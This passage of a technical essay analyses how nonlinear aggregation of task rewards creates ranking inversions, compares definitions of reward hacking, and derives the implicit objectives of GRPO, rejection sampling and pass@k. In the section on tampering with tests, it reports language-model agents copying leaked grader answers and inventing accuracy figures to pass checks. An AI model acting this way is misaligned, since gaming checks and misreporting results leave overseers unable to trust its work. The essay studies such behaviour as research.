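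Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates the theorem for reinforcement learning. With tasks in place of people, its premises are these:

- **Expected value for each task.** Each task has a numerical value, and a policy is better for that task if its expected value is higher.
- **Expected value overall.** The combined ranking also follows an expected value, so the score of a coin flip between two policies is the average of their scores.
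- **Pareto indifference.** If two policies are equally good for every task taken by itself, they are equally good overall.

The conclusion is that the overall score must be a weighted sum of the tasks' expected values, plus a constant.

Comparing policy P with a policy M that always produces (5, 5) shows why. Both have an expected outcome of 5 on each task, so Pareto indifference requires the same overall score for both. P produces (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, so its score must be the average of the scores of those two results. The score of (5, 5) must therefore be halfway between them. The same argument applies to any two sets of results and any odds, and only a function without curvature can meet all these conditions.

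Each of the nonlinear criteria violates a premise. ESR with squares violates Pareto indifference because it scores P at 100 and M at 50. SER satisfies Pareto indifference but violates the overall expected-value premise. It scores (10, 0) and (0, 10) at 100 each, above Q's 72, but scores a coin flip between them at 50, below Q.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a related theorem for training. An ordinary reward function assigns a number to each state and action, regardless of what happened before. They show that if such a function ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining the tasks' expected returns, a weighted sum of the task rewards also produces that order. So, except in degenerate cases, no ordinary reward function can reproduce the full ranking of policies given by a nonlinear SER criterion such as "raise the lowest expected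 return". An ordinary reward function can, however, always make a particular policy rank highest if that policy uses neither memory nor chance.

However, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which numbers to add. If a task's value is the square of its outcome, the ESR score with squares is already a sum of expected values, and all the premises hold. Pitis makes the general point that task values and the overall score can't both measure expected value if a curved function connects them. A designer who accepts the premises still has to find the right scale for each task, but then has no reason to add another curve.

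Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that Harsanyi's premises leave no room for a fair chance. Suppose two people have equal claims to something that only one can have. If the two count equally, Harsanyi's premises give the same score to handing it to the first person as to tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a chance. This amounts to rejecting the overall expected-value premise. SER with a concave rule can express Diamond's view. With square roots, for example, P scores about 4.47 and S only 3.16. With squares, SER instead favours always neglecting the same task.

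Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, answers Diamond by including the fairness of the procedure in the description of each outcome. A coin toss then leads to a different outcome from an outright gift, so a Harsanyi-style function can rank the coin toss higher.

Diamond's objection matters when tasks represent people, as with the taxi's two groups of passengers. It matters little when the tasks are two sets of test problems, because a neglected set of problems isn't owed a fair chance.

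### A month of toxic work

Mertens and colleagues compared the three criteria in a simulated workplace. Three employees, with skill levels of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, rotate among three jobs with toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. An employee's daily dose is the job's toxicity multiplied by 1 minus the employee's skill, plus random noise. An episode lasts 30 days, and each day the agent chooses who does which job.

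The agent's score comes from S-shaped functions that are close to 1 when a dose is safely below a limit and close to 0 when it is far above. For a daily dose d and a monthly dose D, they are:

daily: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(25 − d)))

monthly: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.02(400 − D)))

Each criterion adds the values for the three employees. RSR uses the daily function. ESR applies the monthly function to each month's doses, and SER applies it to the average monthly doses. Mertens and colleagues trained one agent on each criterion, using a different algorithm for each, and a fourth agent on the product of all three scores. They used three random seeds for each agent.

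The agent trained under RSR mostly kept employees on the jobs that matched their skill. Under ESR, the agent rotated them so that everyone's monthly dose stayed near 400, although some daily doses exceeded the limit. Under SER, it kept the two most skilled employees below the monthly limit at the third's expense. The agent trained on the product of the scores gave the third employee the most toxic job even more often. Multiplying the scores did not protect that employee because each score was already a sum over all three people.

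The published numbers explain part of this. If the most skilled employee always does the most toxic job, the daily dose is about 17.5, well under 25, but the month's total is about 525. RSR has no term for the total. The monthly limit is slightly too strict for everyone to meet, because even the most balanced schedule gives each employee about 406 on average, before allowing for noise.

Mertens and colleagues attribute the difference between the ESR and SER schedules to the criteria, but their formulas give some reason for doubt. The balanced schedule scores about 0.47 per employee, or 1.4 in total. Always giving the least skilled employee the most toxic job, while the others alternate, scores almost 2, because two people are safe and the third adds nothing to the score. Much of the daily noise averages out over a month, so these scores are similar under ESR and SER. Sacrificing one employee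 should therefore beat the balanced schedule under ESR too, and the agent trained under ESR probably hadn't found the best policy for that criterion. Part of the difference between the schedules may come from the training algorithms. The experiment, which Mertens and colleagues describe as a proof of concept, is stronger evidence that an S-shaped function can reward sacrificing someone than that this happens under SER but not ESR.

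### Why the agent needs a running total

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms use the Bellman equation, which calculates an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the value of what comes next. Rewards already earned don't affect the choice of action because they add the same amount to every option. Under ESR with a nonlinear rule, however, they can change which action is best.

Suppose an agent has one step left and can add 4 points to its first task or 5 to its second. If it has earned nothing so far, the second task gives the higher sum of squares, 25 rather than 16. If it already has 6 points on the first task, adding to the first gives (10, 0), which scores 100, while adding to the second gives (6, 5), which scores 61. The best action has changed although the environment is the same, so an agent that doesn't know its running totals can't tell the two situations apart.

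The usual remedy is to add the accumulated reward on each task to the agent's state. Kim and colleagues then reward the agent at each step with the rule's value for the new total minus its value for the old one. With squares, going from 6 to 10 earns a reward of 100 − 36 = 64. Over an episode the intermediate values cancel and leave the value of the final total, so ESR becomes an ordinary training problem with a larger state. The inversion remains, and the agent can now pursue it more effectively.

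Designers sometimes add extra rewards as hints. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) warn in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that hints that would be harmless in ordinary training can change the best policy when they pass through a nonlinear function with the other rewards. They suggest that the agent may need to track the hints as a separate objective.

The need for a running total is less clear under SER. Mertens and colleagues say that SER needs one too, and it does help an agent that can't randomise, because the agent can balance two tasks by alternating between them only if it keeps track of which is next. Kim and colleagues point out that the best SER policy needn't depend on accumulated reward if the agent can choose at random. In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024)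 explain that for SER the running total should contain expected rewards instead of actual ones, since good luck in one episode doesn't change the long-run average.

Even that total can be insufficient, as Ding and colleagues show with a game in which a trader flies to another planet and back. The aim is to find the fastest policy that succeeds at least 88 per cent of the time. On the way home, the direct route succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes 7.9 time units on average, while the indirect route always succeeds and takes 10. The direct route home is faster and meets the target on its own, but if the trader also flew out by the direct route, which has the same success rate, only 81 per cent of round trips succeed. The best policy is to fly out directly and return indirectly, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes 14.5 units on average. To find it, the agent on the second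 planet must account for the trips that failed before reaching that planet.

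## Does such an inversion count as reward hacking?

Researchers differ on whether an inversion, a disagreement between two rankings, counts as reward hacking. A mathematical definition from 2022 covers the agent that prefers (10, 1) to (6, 6). Under a definition from 2024, the answer depends on how well a reference policy performs. Many studies from 2026 use the term mainly for cheating on tests, which this agent never does. The figures below are illustrative calculations unless credited to a source.

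### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions over a set of policies in a fixed environment. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one function and J₂(π) its expected return under the other. The two functions are a hackable pair if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

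A proxy and a true reward are unhackable if no change of policy that raises the proxy lowers the true reward. The two functions can still differ, because one may score two policies equally while the other scores them differently.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is a task, and the robot's return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Suppose every room is truly worth 1. If the designer rewards only the attic and bedroom, the designer's reward function and the true one are unhackable. Rewarding only the attic creates an inversion. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2.

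Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding each with 1 produces no inversion. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (reward 2) above the kitchen alone (reward 1), although the pair is truly worth 2.5 and the kitchen 3.

Squaring can cause an inversion even with the milder values. The rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2 become 1, 2.25 and 4. The kitchen alone, with a true value of 2, now scores 4, while the attic and bedroom together, with a true value of 2.5, score only 3.25. The robot can clean eight sets of rooms, which makes 28 comparisons between pairs of sets. Squaring reverses only this one, but a single reversal is enough to make the functions hackable.

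Each room is a pass/fail task, but pass/fail outcomes give the protection described earlier only if every pass has the same value. Here, squaring leaves the attic's reward unchanged but doubles the kitchen's, so it acts like a weighted sum with the wrong weights.

### What changes when the agent can gamble

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost no useful proxy is unhackable when the agent can act at random. Their Theorem 1 applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and every other policy with only slightly different action probabilities. Two reward functions are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

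The reason is easiest to see when the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode and then follow one of two policies throughout. Suppose a single task has possible outcomes of 0, 5 and 10, and the proxy squares them. Under the true reward, a certain 5 is worth as much as a 50 per cent chance of 10. Under the proxy, the certain 5 scores 25, the same as a 25 per cent chance of 10. Every gamble with a chance of 10 between 25 and 50 per cent is therefore an inversion. A 40 per cent chance, for example, has an expected outcome of 4 but an expected proxy score of 40.

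The same reasoning works for any policy. Under each reward function, some mixture of the best and worst policies ties with the given policy. If the odds in that mixture differ between the two functions, a mixture with odds in between ranks above the policy under one function and below it under the other. The two functions avoid an inversion only if the odds match for every policy, and then they rank all the policies identically.

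We can apply this to a rule that transforms each task outcome separately. Suppose the agent can choose among at least three levels of an outcome, which it receives in a single step. If the transformed values don't lie on a straight line, some gamble between a higher and a lower level is worth the same as a level in between under the true reward but not under the proxy. A small change in the odds then creates an inversion, even with only one task. Coarse scales can prevent inversions when the set of results is fixed, but they don't prevent this kind. For example, suppose the outcomes are 0, 1 and 2 and the proxy squares them. A 40 per cent chance of 2, and otherwise 0, has an expected outcome of 0.8, which is worse than a certain 1, but its expected square is 1.6, so the proxy ranks it higher.

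Most agents choose at random at every step instead of tossing one coin at the start, and the effect isn't the same. In a corridor, a coin toss at the start sends the agent all the way left or all the way right, while a toss at every step makes it wander. For these policies, Skalse and colleagues use visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less if there is a discount factor. If R(s, a) is the reward for that action, the expected return is

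J(π) = sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions

Expected return is linear in the visit counts, however complicated the environment. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, policies with equal return lie on a flat surface. When the surfaces for two reward functions aren't parallel, moving in some direction raises one return and lowers the other. A set of policies that extends a little way in every direction must include such a move. If the surfaces are parallel, the two functions rank the policies either identically or in exactly reversed order, and reversed functions are hackable too.

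The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only policies that almost always take the same action in each state. Both sets still leave room to change a policy slightly in any direction.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general form of the theorem by comparing the slopes of two expected returns as the action probabilities change. This version also covers an agent that has the right reward function but plans with an inaccurate model of its environment.

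### Choosing from a finite list of policies

Useful unhackable proxies exist when the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that every reward function then has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the original and does not give them all the same score.

For the proof, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward until every reward has the opposite sign. The ranking must change somewhere along the way, and because the list of policies is finite, the first change is a tie between policies that the true reward separates. The reward at that point is a proxy that ties these policies without reversing the order of any pair. They also show how to choose the path so that the policies never all tie at once.

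The original theorem requires only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that this isn't enough. A proxy can only rank two policies correctly, reverse them or tie them, and none of these gives the partner required by the theorem's conclusion. The corrected version requires that the visit counts don't all lie on one line.

Theorem 2 guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but not that a given proxy is safe. The squared cleaning rewards already fail on the eight fixed sets of rooms. Raising the rewards to the power 1.5 instead gets all 28 comparisons right, although the attic and bedroom beat the kitchen by only 2.837 to 2.828. (Skalse and colleagues released software that checks small environments for such orderings.) This proxy still fails when the robot can gamble. Cleaning the bedroom for certain is worth 1.5 and a 70 per cent chance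 of cleaning the kitchen is worth 1.4, but the proxy scores the bedroom at about 1.84 and the gamble at about 1.98.

### Rules that depend on totals or averages

Both theorems assume that each reward depends only on the current state and action. RSR satisfies this condition because it transforms each step's reward separately. ESR violates it when outcomes build up over several steps, because the value of further points then depends on the running totals. Skalse and Abate show that ordinary reward functions can't express any of the standard risk-averse utility functions either.

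The usual remedy for ESR is to add those totals to the state, which also restores the theorems' assumption. If the number of possible totals is finite, Theorem 1 applies to the enlarged environment.

Enlarging the state doesn't make the theorem apply to SER. An ordinary reward function always scores a coin toss between two policies at the average of their scores, whatever the state contains, and a nonlinear SER rule doesn't. The definition of a hackable pair can still be extended to SER, because it requires only two rankings of the same policies. Under this extended definition, SER with squares is hackable too, since it ranks always producing (10, 0) above always producing (6, 6).

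### Worse than a reference policy

If nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable, calling a proxy hackable doesn't help designers tell a dangerous one from a usable one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that unhackability is too strict a standard. They also want a definition to exclude proxies that nobody would reasonably choose. For example, training on the negative of the true reward would give terrible results, but they doubt it should count as reward hacking.

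Their definition uses a reference policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

In one experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a few self-driving cars shared a simulated motorway with human drivers. The true reward was the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. The two correlate in ordinary traffic, but the trained cars blocked an on-ramp, which let the motorway traffic move freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the reference policy to −57,380. In all five environments they tested, training on the proxy alone gave a worse true reward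 than the reference policy.

In the running example, the agent can choose (2, 2), (6, 6) or (10, 1) and trains on the sum of squares. This proxy is highest for (10, 1), so the trained agent chooses it and gets an average of 5.5. If the reference policy chooses (6, 6) nine times in ten and (2, 2) otherwise, its average is 5.6, so the trained agent is reward hacking. If the reference policy instead chooses each of these half the time, its average is only 4, and the same trained agent isn't reward hacking. With a reference policy that mixes these two choices, the trained agent counts as reward hacking only if the reference policy chooses (6, 6) more than seven times in eight.

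The proxy correlates perfectly with the true reward in both cases, because neither reference policy ever chooses (10, 1). If the reference policy instead tossed a coin between (6, 6) and (10, 1), the outcome with the higher proxy would have the lower average. The correlation would then be negative, so the sum of squares wouldn't qualify as a proxy. If the reference policy always chose (6, 6), neither reward would vary, so the correlation would be undefined and the definition wouldn't apply, even though training would have made the agent worse.

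Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use a simpler test for the proxy itself. They call a proxy misspecified if its best policy earns less true reward than the best policy available. The three tests give these results for the example:

| Source | Test | Result for the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Do the proxy and true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders? | Hackable, because of (6, 6) and (10, 1) |
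| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Is the proxy's best policy worse than the best available? | Misspecified, 5.5 against 6 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Is the policy optimised for a correlated proxy worse than the reference policy? | Hacking if the reference averages 5.6, but not if it averages 4 |

These tests suit different decisions. A designer deciding whether to replace the old agent with the trained one needs the comparison with the reference policy. A designer choosing an aggregation rule learns more by comparing the trained agent with the best available result. Suppose training moves the agent from (2, 2) to (6, 6) and then to (10, 1). The proxy rises from 8 to 72 to 101, while the average rises from 2 to 6 and then falls to 5.5. The average ends far above its starting point, but a different rule could have kept it at 6.

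Laidlaw and colleagues also use their definition to design a safeguard that penalises the agent for visiting states and actions that are rare under the reference policy. With their preferred form of the penalty, the trained cars reached a true reward of about −1,150, better than the reference policy. The safeguard would also work in the running example if the reference policy never chose (10, 1), because that option would then be off limits.

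### Is the agent only doing what it was told?

An agent trained on squared outcomes does exactly what its designer rewarded, but so do the agents in many standard examples of reward hacking. In the example that opens Skalse and colleagues' paper, a boat in a racing game earns reward by spinning in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. The word "hacking" may seem unfair to all of these agents, and Knox and colleagues likewise complain that using the term blames the agent.

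Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems in *AI Finds A Way*. They separate systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment, although they say the categories overlap. An agent trained on squared rewards would belong in the first group. Refusing to call its behaviour reward hacking because it follows the reward would also exclude much of what researchers have always called reward hacking.

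A more serious objection is that reward hacking usually involves something the evaluation missed, while the outcomes in the running example are complete and accurate. *EvalSafetyGap* lists four mechanisms: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting tests, manipulating the environment the program runs in, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. Squaring accurate outcomes doesn't fit any of them well.

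The kind of reward hacking closest to such an inversion is neglect. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) analyses neglect with a model from economics, in which an agent divides limited effort among several qualities but the evaluation covers only some of them. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent puts too little effort into the others. The agent can also neglect a quality that the evaluation measures but underweights.

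Squaring the per-task rewards causes this kind of neglect through task weights that change as the agent learns. The worse the agent gets at a task, the less reward it gains by starting to improve. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trace many cases of reward hacking to designers who misjudge the cumulative effect of small rewards or of several objectives. On that view, a badly chosen aggregation rule is a familiar kind of design error.

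### If the designer wants uneven results

The definition of a hackable pair is symmetric, so swapping the true reward and the proxy doesn't change whether the pair is hackable. Mathematics can establish that the average and the sum of squares conflict, but not which of them is wrong.

Suppose the designer values outcomes in proportion to their squares but trains the agent on the average because it is simpler. The agent chooses (6, 6), which is worth 72 to the designer. A reference policy that chooses (10, 1) nine times in ten and (2, 2) otherwise has an expected value of 91.7. Under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, the agent trained on the average is now reward hacking.

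Calling an inversion reward hacking therefore requires evidence about what the designer wanted.

### Inversions that training never reaches

Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". If the cleaning robot has time for all three rooms, cleaning them all is best under both the true rewards and their squares. The robot never has to choose between the kitchen and the other two rooms, so the inversion does no harm.

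An agent may also fail to find a result that scores higher on its proxy. Suppose it can move from (6, 6) to (10, 1) only through (7, 4), (8, 3) and (9, 2). The first step lowers the sum of squares from 72 to 65, but the later steps raise it to 101. An agent that changes its behaviour in small steps could stay at (6, 6), while one that sometimes tries very uneven results could discover that they earn more reward.

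Skalse and colleagues recommend that future work consider how likely training is to encounter each policy. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so a proxy that undervalues solving it causes little concern. They also suggest ignoring inversions in which the true rewards differ by less than some tolerance. The averages of (6, 6) and (10, 1) differ by 0.5, so this inversion would not count under a tolerance of 1 point.

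Pan and colleagues built faulty proxies on purpose and found that training on them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. So it makes sense to call an aggregation rule hackable when it produces inversions, and to reserve "reward hacking" for cases where an agent has learned to exploit them.

### Tampering with tests

Many studies from 2026 use "reward hacking" for particular actions by language-model agents. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as searching logs, processing data and speeding up programs. The models could run commands and edit files in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the correct results, and Thaman used fixed rules to search the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, including tampering with evaluation code, copying leaked answers and skipping required steps.

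The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model attempted only ten instances from each of the four task families, plus 35 chains of linked tasks, so small differences between models mean little. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found that the rules were right in 47.

In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log. It found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them. Thaman recorded the run as both correct and an exploit. If the designer cared only about getting the right identifiers, the run lost no true reward, so there was no inversion. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. It passed the automated checks without doing the task by reading the submission checker, inventing plausible accuracy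 figures and submitting an empty model file.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines reward hacking by the agent's actions. Changing, deleting or weakening a test counts even if the final program is correct, while merely reading the tests doesn't. This definition is easier to apply to a record of an agent's actions because it doesn't require estimating the true reward. For the same reason, it can't identify an agent that works honestly towards a badly combined score.

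*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) defines reward hacking more broadly, as exploiting shortcuts that meet a task's formal requirements but violate its intended objective. An agent that neglects one task to raise a sum of squares arguably fits this definition. However, the benchmark detects only exploits that its designers planted in advance, so it wouldn't detect this behavior either.

Thaman uses "reward hacking" for cases where an agent targets the reward or how it is measured, and "specification gaming" for the broader category where an agent meets the literal objective but not the intended one. By these definitions, choosing (10, 1) over (6, 6) is specification gaming. Skalse and colleagues cite a similar distinction between tampering with a reward and gaming it, but count both as reward hacking.

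The difference affects which remedy will work. Thaman reduced the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent by restricting access to files, verifying each step and protecting the evaluation code, with almost no change in task success. These measures would not stop an agent trained on squared outcomes from reaching (10, 1), because it can do so without touching a protected file. Its designer would have to change the aggregation rule or limit how far training optimizes it.

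## Do current training methods contain such functions?

Several widely used training methods apply a nonlinear function to rewards or success rates. Their designers mostly chose these functions to stabilize learning, not to favor even or uneven results, but the functions still change what the agent learns. The figures below are illustrative calculations unless credited to a source.

### Clipped scores in Atari games

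In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DQN, an agent that learned to play dozens of Atari video games with the same settings for each. The games differ enormously in how many points they give, so DQN clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where every reward is already in that range. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, but DQN receives a reward of 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent with clipped rewards maximises how often it is rewarded instead of how many points it scores.

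Clipping is an RSR rule because it transforms the reward at each step. After clipping, two pellets worth 25 points each give a total reward of 2, while a ghost worth 1,600 points gives a reward of 1. Clipping can therefore reverse the ranking by favouring many small rewards over one large one, even within a single task.

van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to remove the clipping without making learning unstable. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the values that the network has to predict. It trains the network on the rescaled values and adjusts the last layer so that the predictions in points stay the same. They compared three versions of one agent on 57 games. With raw rewards, the typical size of a training update differed between games by more than six orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate could suit them all. With clipping the range was almost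 four orders of magnitude, and with Pop-Art it was less than two.

The agents also played differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent did not favour ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent rushed to shoot the mothership, which earns many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy scored more over a whole game. van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to short-sightedness. Both agents considered only the next dozen or so seconds, so even the undistorted objective differed from the score over a whole game. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in score was 0.4 per cent, but the mean was 34 per cent.

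Researchers did not abandon reward clipping immediately. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on all 57 games. The agent reached a median of 110 per cent of human performance with clipped rewards and 101 per cent with unclipped rewards. Without Pop-Art, the same agent barely reached 60 per cent with clipped rewards and was close to zero with unclipped ones.

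A nonlinear method called target compression, in which the agent learns a squashed version of each action's value, later overtook Pop-Art. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it became the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards. Leading agents such as Agent57 used it. Because the squashing function always rises, it leaves the order of the actions unchanged when outcomes are certain. When outcomes are random, the agent learns an average of squashed values, which can change the order. With a square root, for example, a guaranteed 25 points is worth 5, while an even chance of 64 points or nothing is worth 4, although it yields 32 points on average. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) also notes that such transforms shift the emphasis of learning.

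### An objective built from success rates

Pop-Art subtracts one mean and divides by one standard deviation for a whole game, so it doesn't change which policy is best in that game. Current methods for training language models to reason often do the same arithmetic separately for each question, which has a different effect.

In this kind of training, a model answers each question several times and an automatic checker marks every answer right or wrong. The model's success rate on a question, p, is the probability that one answer is right. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms all maximise the same kind of quantity:

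average over questions of h(p)

where h is a rising function that depends on the algorithm. If each question is a task, p is the expected task outcome and h is the function applied to it, so this is an SER rule. The protection that pass/fail outcomes usually give is lost, because h acts on a success rate, which can take any value from 0 to 1.

To derive h, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to some question. The success rate p is the sum of π(y) over the correct answers. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. The algorithm draws a group of answers, gives each a weight, and moves the parameters by the average of

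weight × ∇log π(y)

The gradient ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes answer y more likely, and it equals ∇π(y)/π(y).

Plain REINFORCE, the oldest of these algorithms, gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0. Each answer is sampled with probability π(y), which cancels the denominator in ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y). The average update is therefore the sum of ∇π(y) over the correct answers, which is ∇p. This is gradient ascent on the success rate p, so h(p) = p.

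Rejection sampling samples answers and trains only on the correct ones. Each correct answer y has probability π(y)/p among these, so the average update is ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p. In practice the algorithm draws a fixed number of answers and skips the question if all are wrong, so h only approximates the logarithm. Davis and Recht give the exact function, which approaches log p (plus a constant) as the number of answers grows.

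### GRPO's division by the standard deviation

DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for mathematical reasoning and later used it for its model R1. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as widely adopted for reasoning models and agents. GRPO subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which serves as its weight.

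Suppose the model answers a question eight times. If four answers are right, the average mark and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers get an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. If only one answer is right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the right answer would get 0.875.

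The idealised derivation replaces the group's average and standard deviation with their true values, p and √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting p doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero, and subtracting the same number from every weight takes away nothing on average. Dividing by the standard deviation turns ∇p into

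∇p / √(p(1 − p))

In the ideal case, GRPO therefore maximises h(p) = 2 arcsin √p, the function whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, reach the same function and note that statisticians have long used it to stabilise the variance of a measured proportion. Davis and Recht say they aren't sure why it should be a good function to maximise.

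The slope shows how much a small improvement counts. It is lowest at a success rate of 0.5, where it is 2, and reaches about 4.6 at both 0.05 and 0.95. The function is concave from 0 to 0.5, where the slope falls, and convex from 0.5 to 1, where the slope rises, so GRPO contains both kinds of inversion.

Success rates of 1.0 and 0.30 on two questions average 0.65, and GRPO's function gives them a total of 3.14 + 1.16 = 4.30. A rate of 0.75 on both questions has a higher average but totals only 2.09 + 2.09 = 4.19. The uneven pair scores as much as a rate of about 0.77 on each question. Below one half, the effect reverses. A rate of 0.15 on both questions scores 1.59, slightly more than the 1.57 for rates of 0 and 0.5, even though those average 0.25.

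If one question in a pair is fully solved and the other has a success rate of x, the equally distributed equivalent is (1 + √x)/2. The gap between this and the average is largest at x = 0.25, where it reaches 0.125. With two questions, GRPO's convex part can therefore lower average success by at most 12.5 percentage points.

### Real groups are small

The idealised function assumes very large groups. In a small group, all the answers often get the same mark when the success rate is near 0 or 1. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. For example, a model with a success rate of 0.95 gets every answer right in about 66 per cent of groups of eight. The slope near 1 is therefore much gentler in practice than in the idealised function.

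Under Davis and Recht's exact formula, the inversion in the example disappears with groups of eight answers, where rates of 1.0 and 0.30 score 2.77 and rates of 0.75 and 0.75 score 3.06. The uneven pair scores higher only with groups of more than 150 answers. Milder inversions remain even with groups of eight. For example, rates of 1.0 and 0.46, which average 0.73, score 3.08, slightly more than the 3.06 for 0.75 and 0.75. Using the arcsine to predict GRPO's behavior with ordinary groups therefore overestimates how strongly it favors uneven results.

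GRPO also usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that a larger constant brings the function closer to p itself.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, measured how much group size matters on 215,608 mathematics problems from the Big-Math dataset, each with a success rate from 64 attempts by the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated the share of the total training signal that goes to problems with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9. This share is 13.9 per cent without the division and 24.7 per cent with the division and very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the division raised it only from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent.

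### Log-odds, pass@k and hard questions

The derivation works for other weightings too. If an algorithm divides by some quantity that depends on p, the slope of h is 1 over that quantity. Dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), instead of the standard deviation gives a function close to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as Davis and Recht note. Like GRPO's function, it is shaped like an S turned on its side, but its ends are much steeper. Under log-odds, success rates of 0.99 and 0.10 score higher than 0.75 and 0.75, although the first pair averages only 0.545.

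Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each answer is independently right with probability p, all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its slope, k(1 − p)^(k − 1), falls as p rises when k is at least 2, so the function is concave. With k = 8, a small improvement at a success rate of 0.05 raises pass@k about 90 times as much as the same improvement at 0.5. Summed over two tasks, pass@8 is 1.88 for success rates of (0.3, 0.3) and 1.57 for (1.0, 0.1), so the first pair scores higher even though its average success rate is 0.3 and the second pair's is 0.55.

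Thrampoulidis and colleagues argue that users typically ask a model several times and look for an answer that works. If users can recognise a right answer, pass@8 measures what they want, and ranking (0.3, 0.3) first is correct.

Pass@k also appears in rejection sampling. For groups of M answers, Davis and Recht's exact function equals pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + ... + pass@M/M. Unlike the logarithm, this sum stays finite at a success rate of zero, so a question the model can't solve at all doesn't dominate the others.

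Some developers also give extra weight to hard questions. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyse a version that multiplies GRPO's update by 1 − p, and they regard the prioritised sampling used for Kimi 1.5 as effectively equivalent. This weighting produces the function arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)). Its slope, √((1 − p)/p), falls over the whole range, so the weighting removes the convex half of GRPO's function and all the inversions that favour uneven rates.

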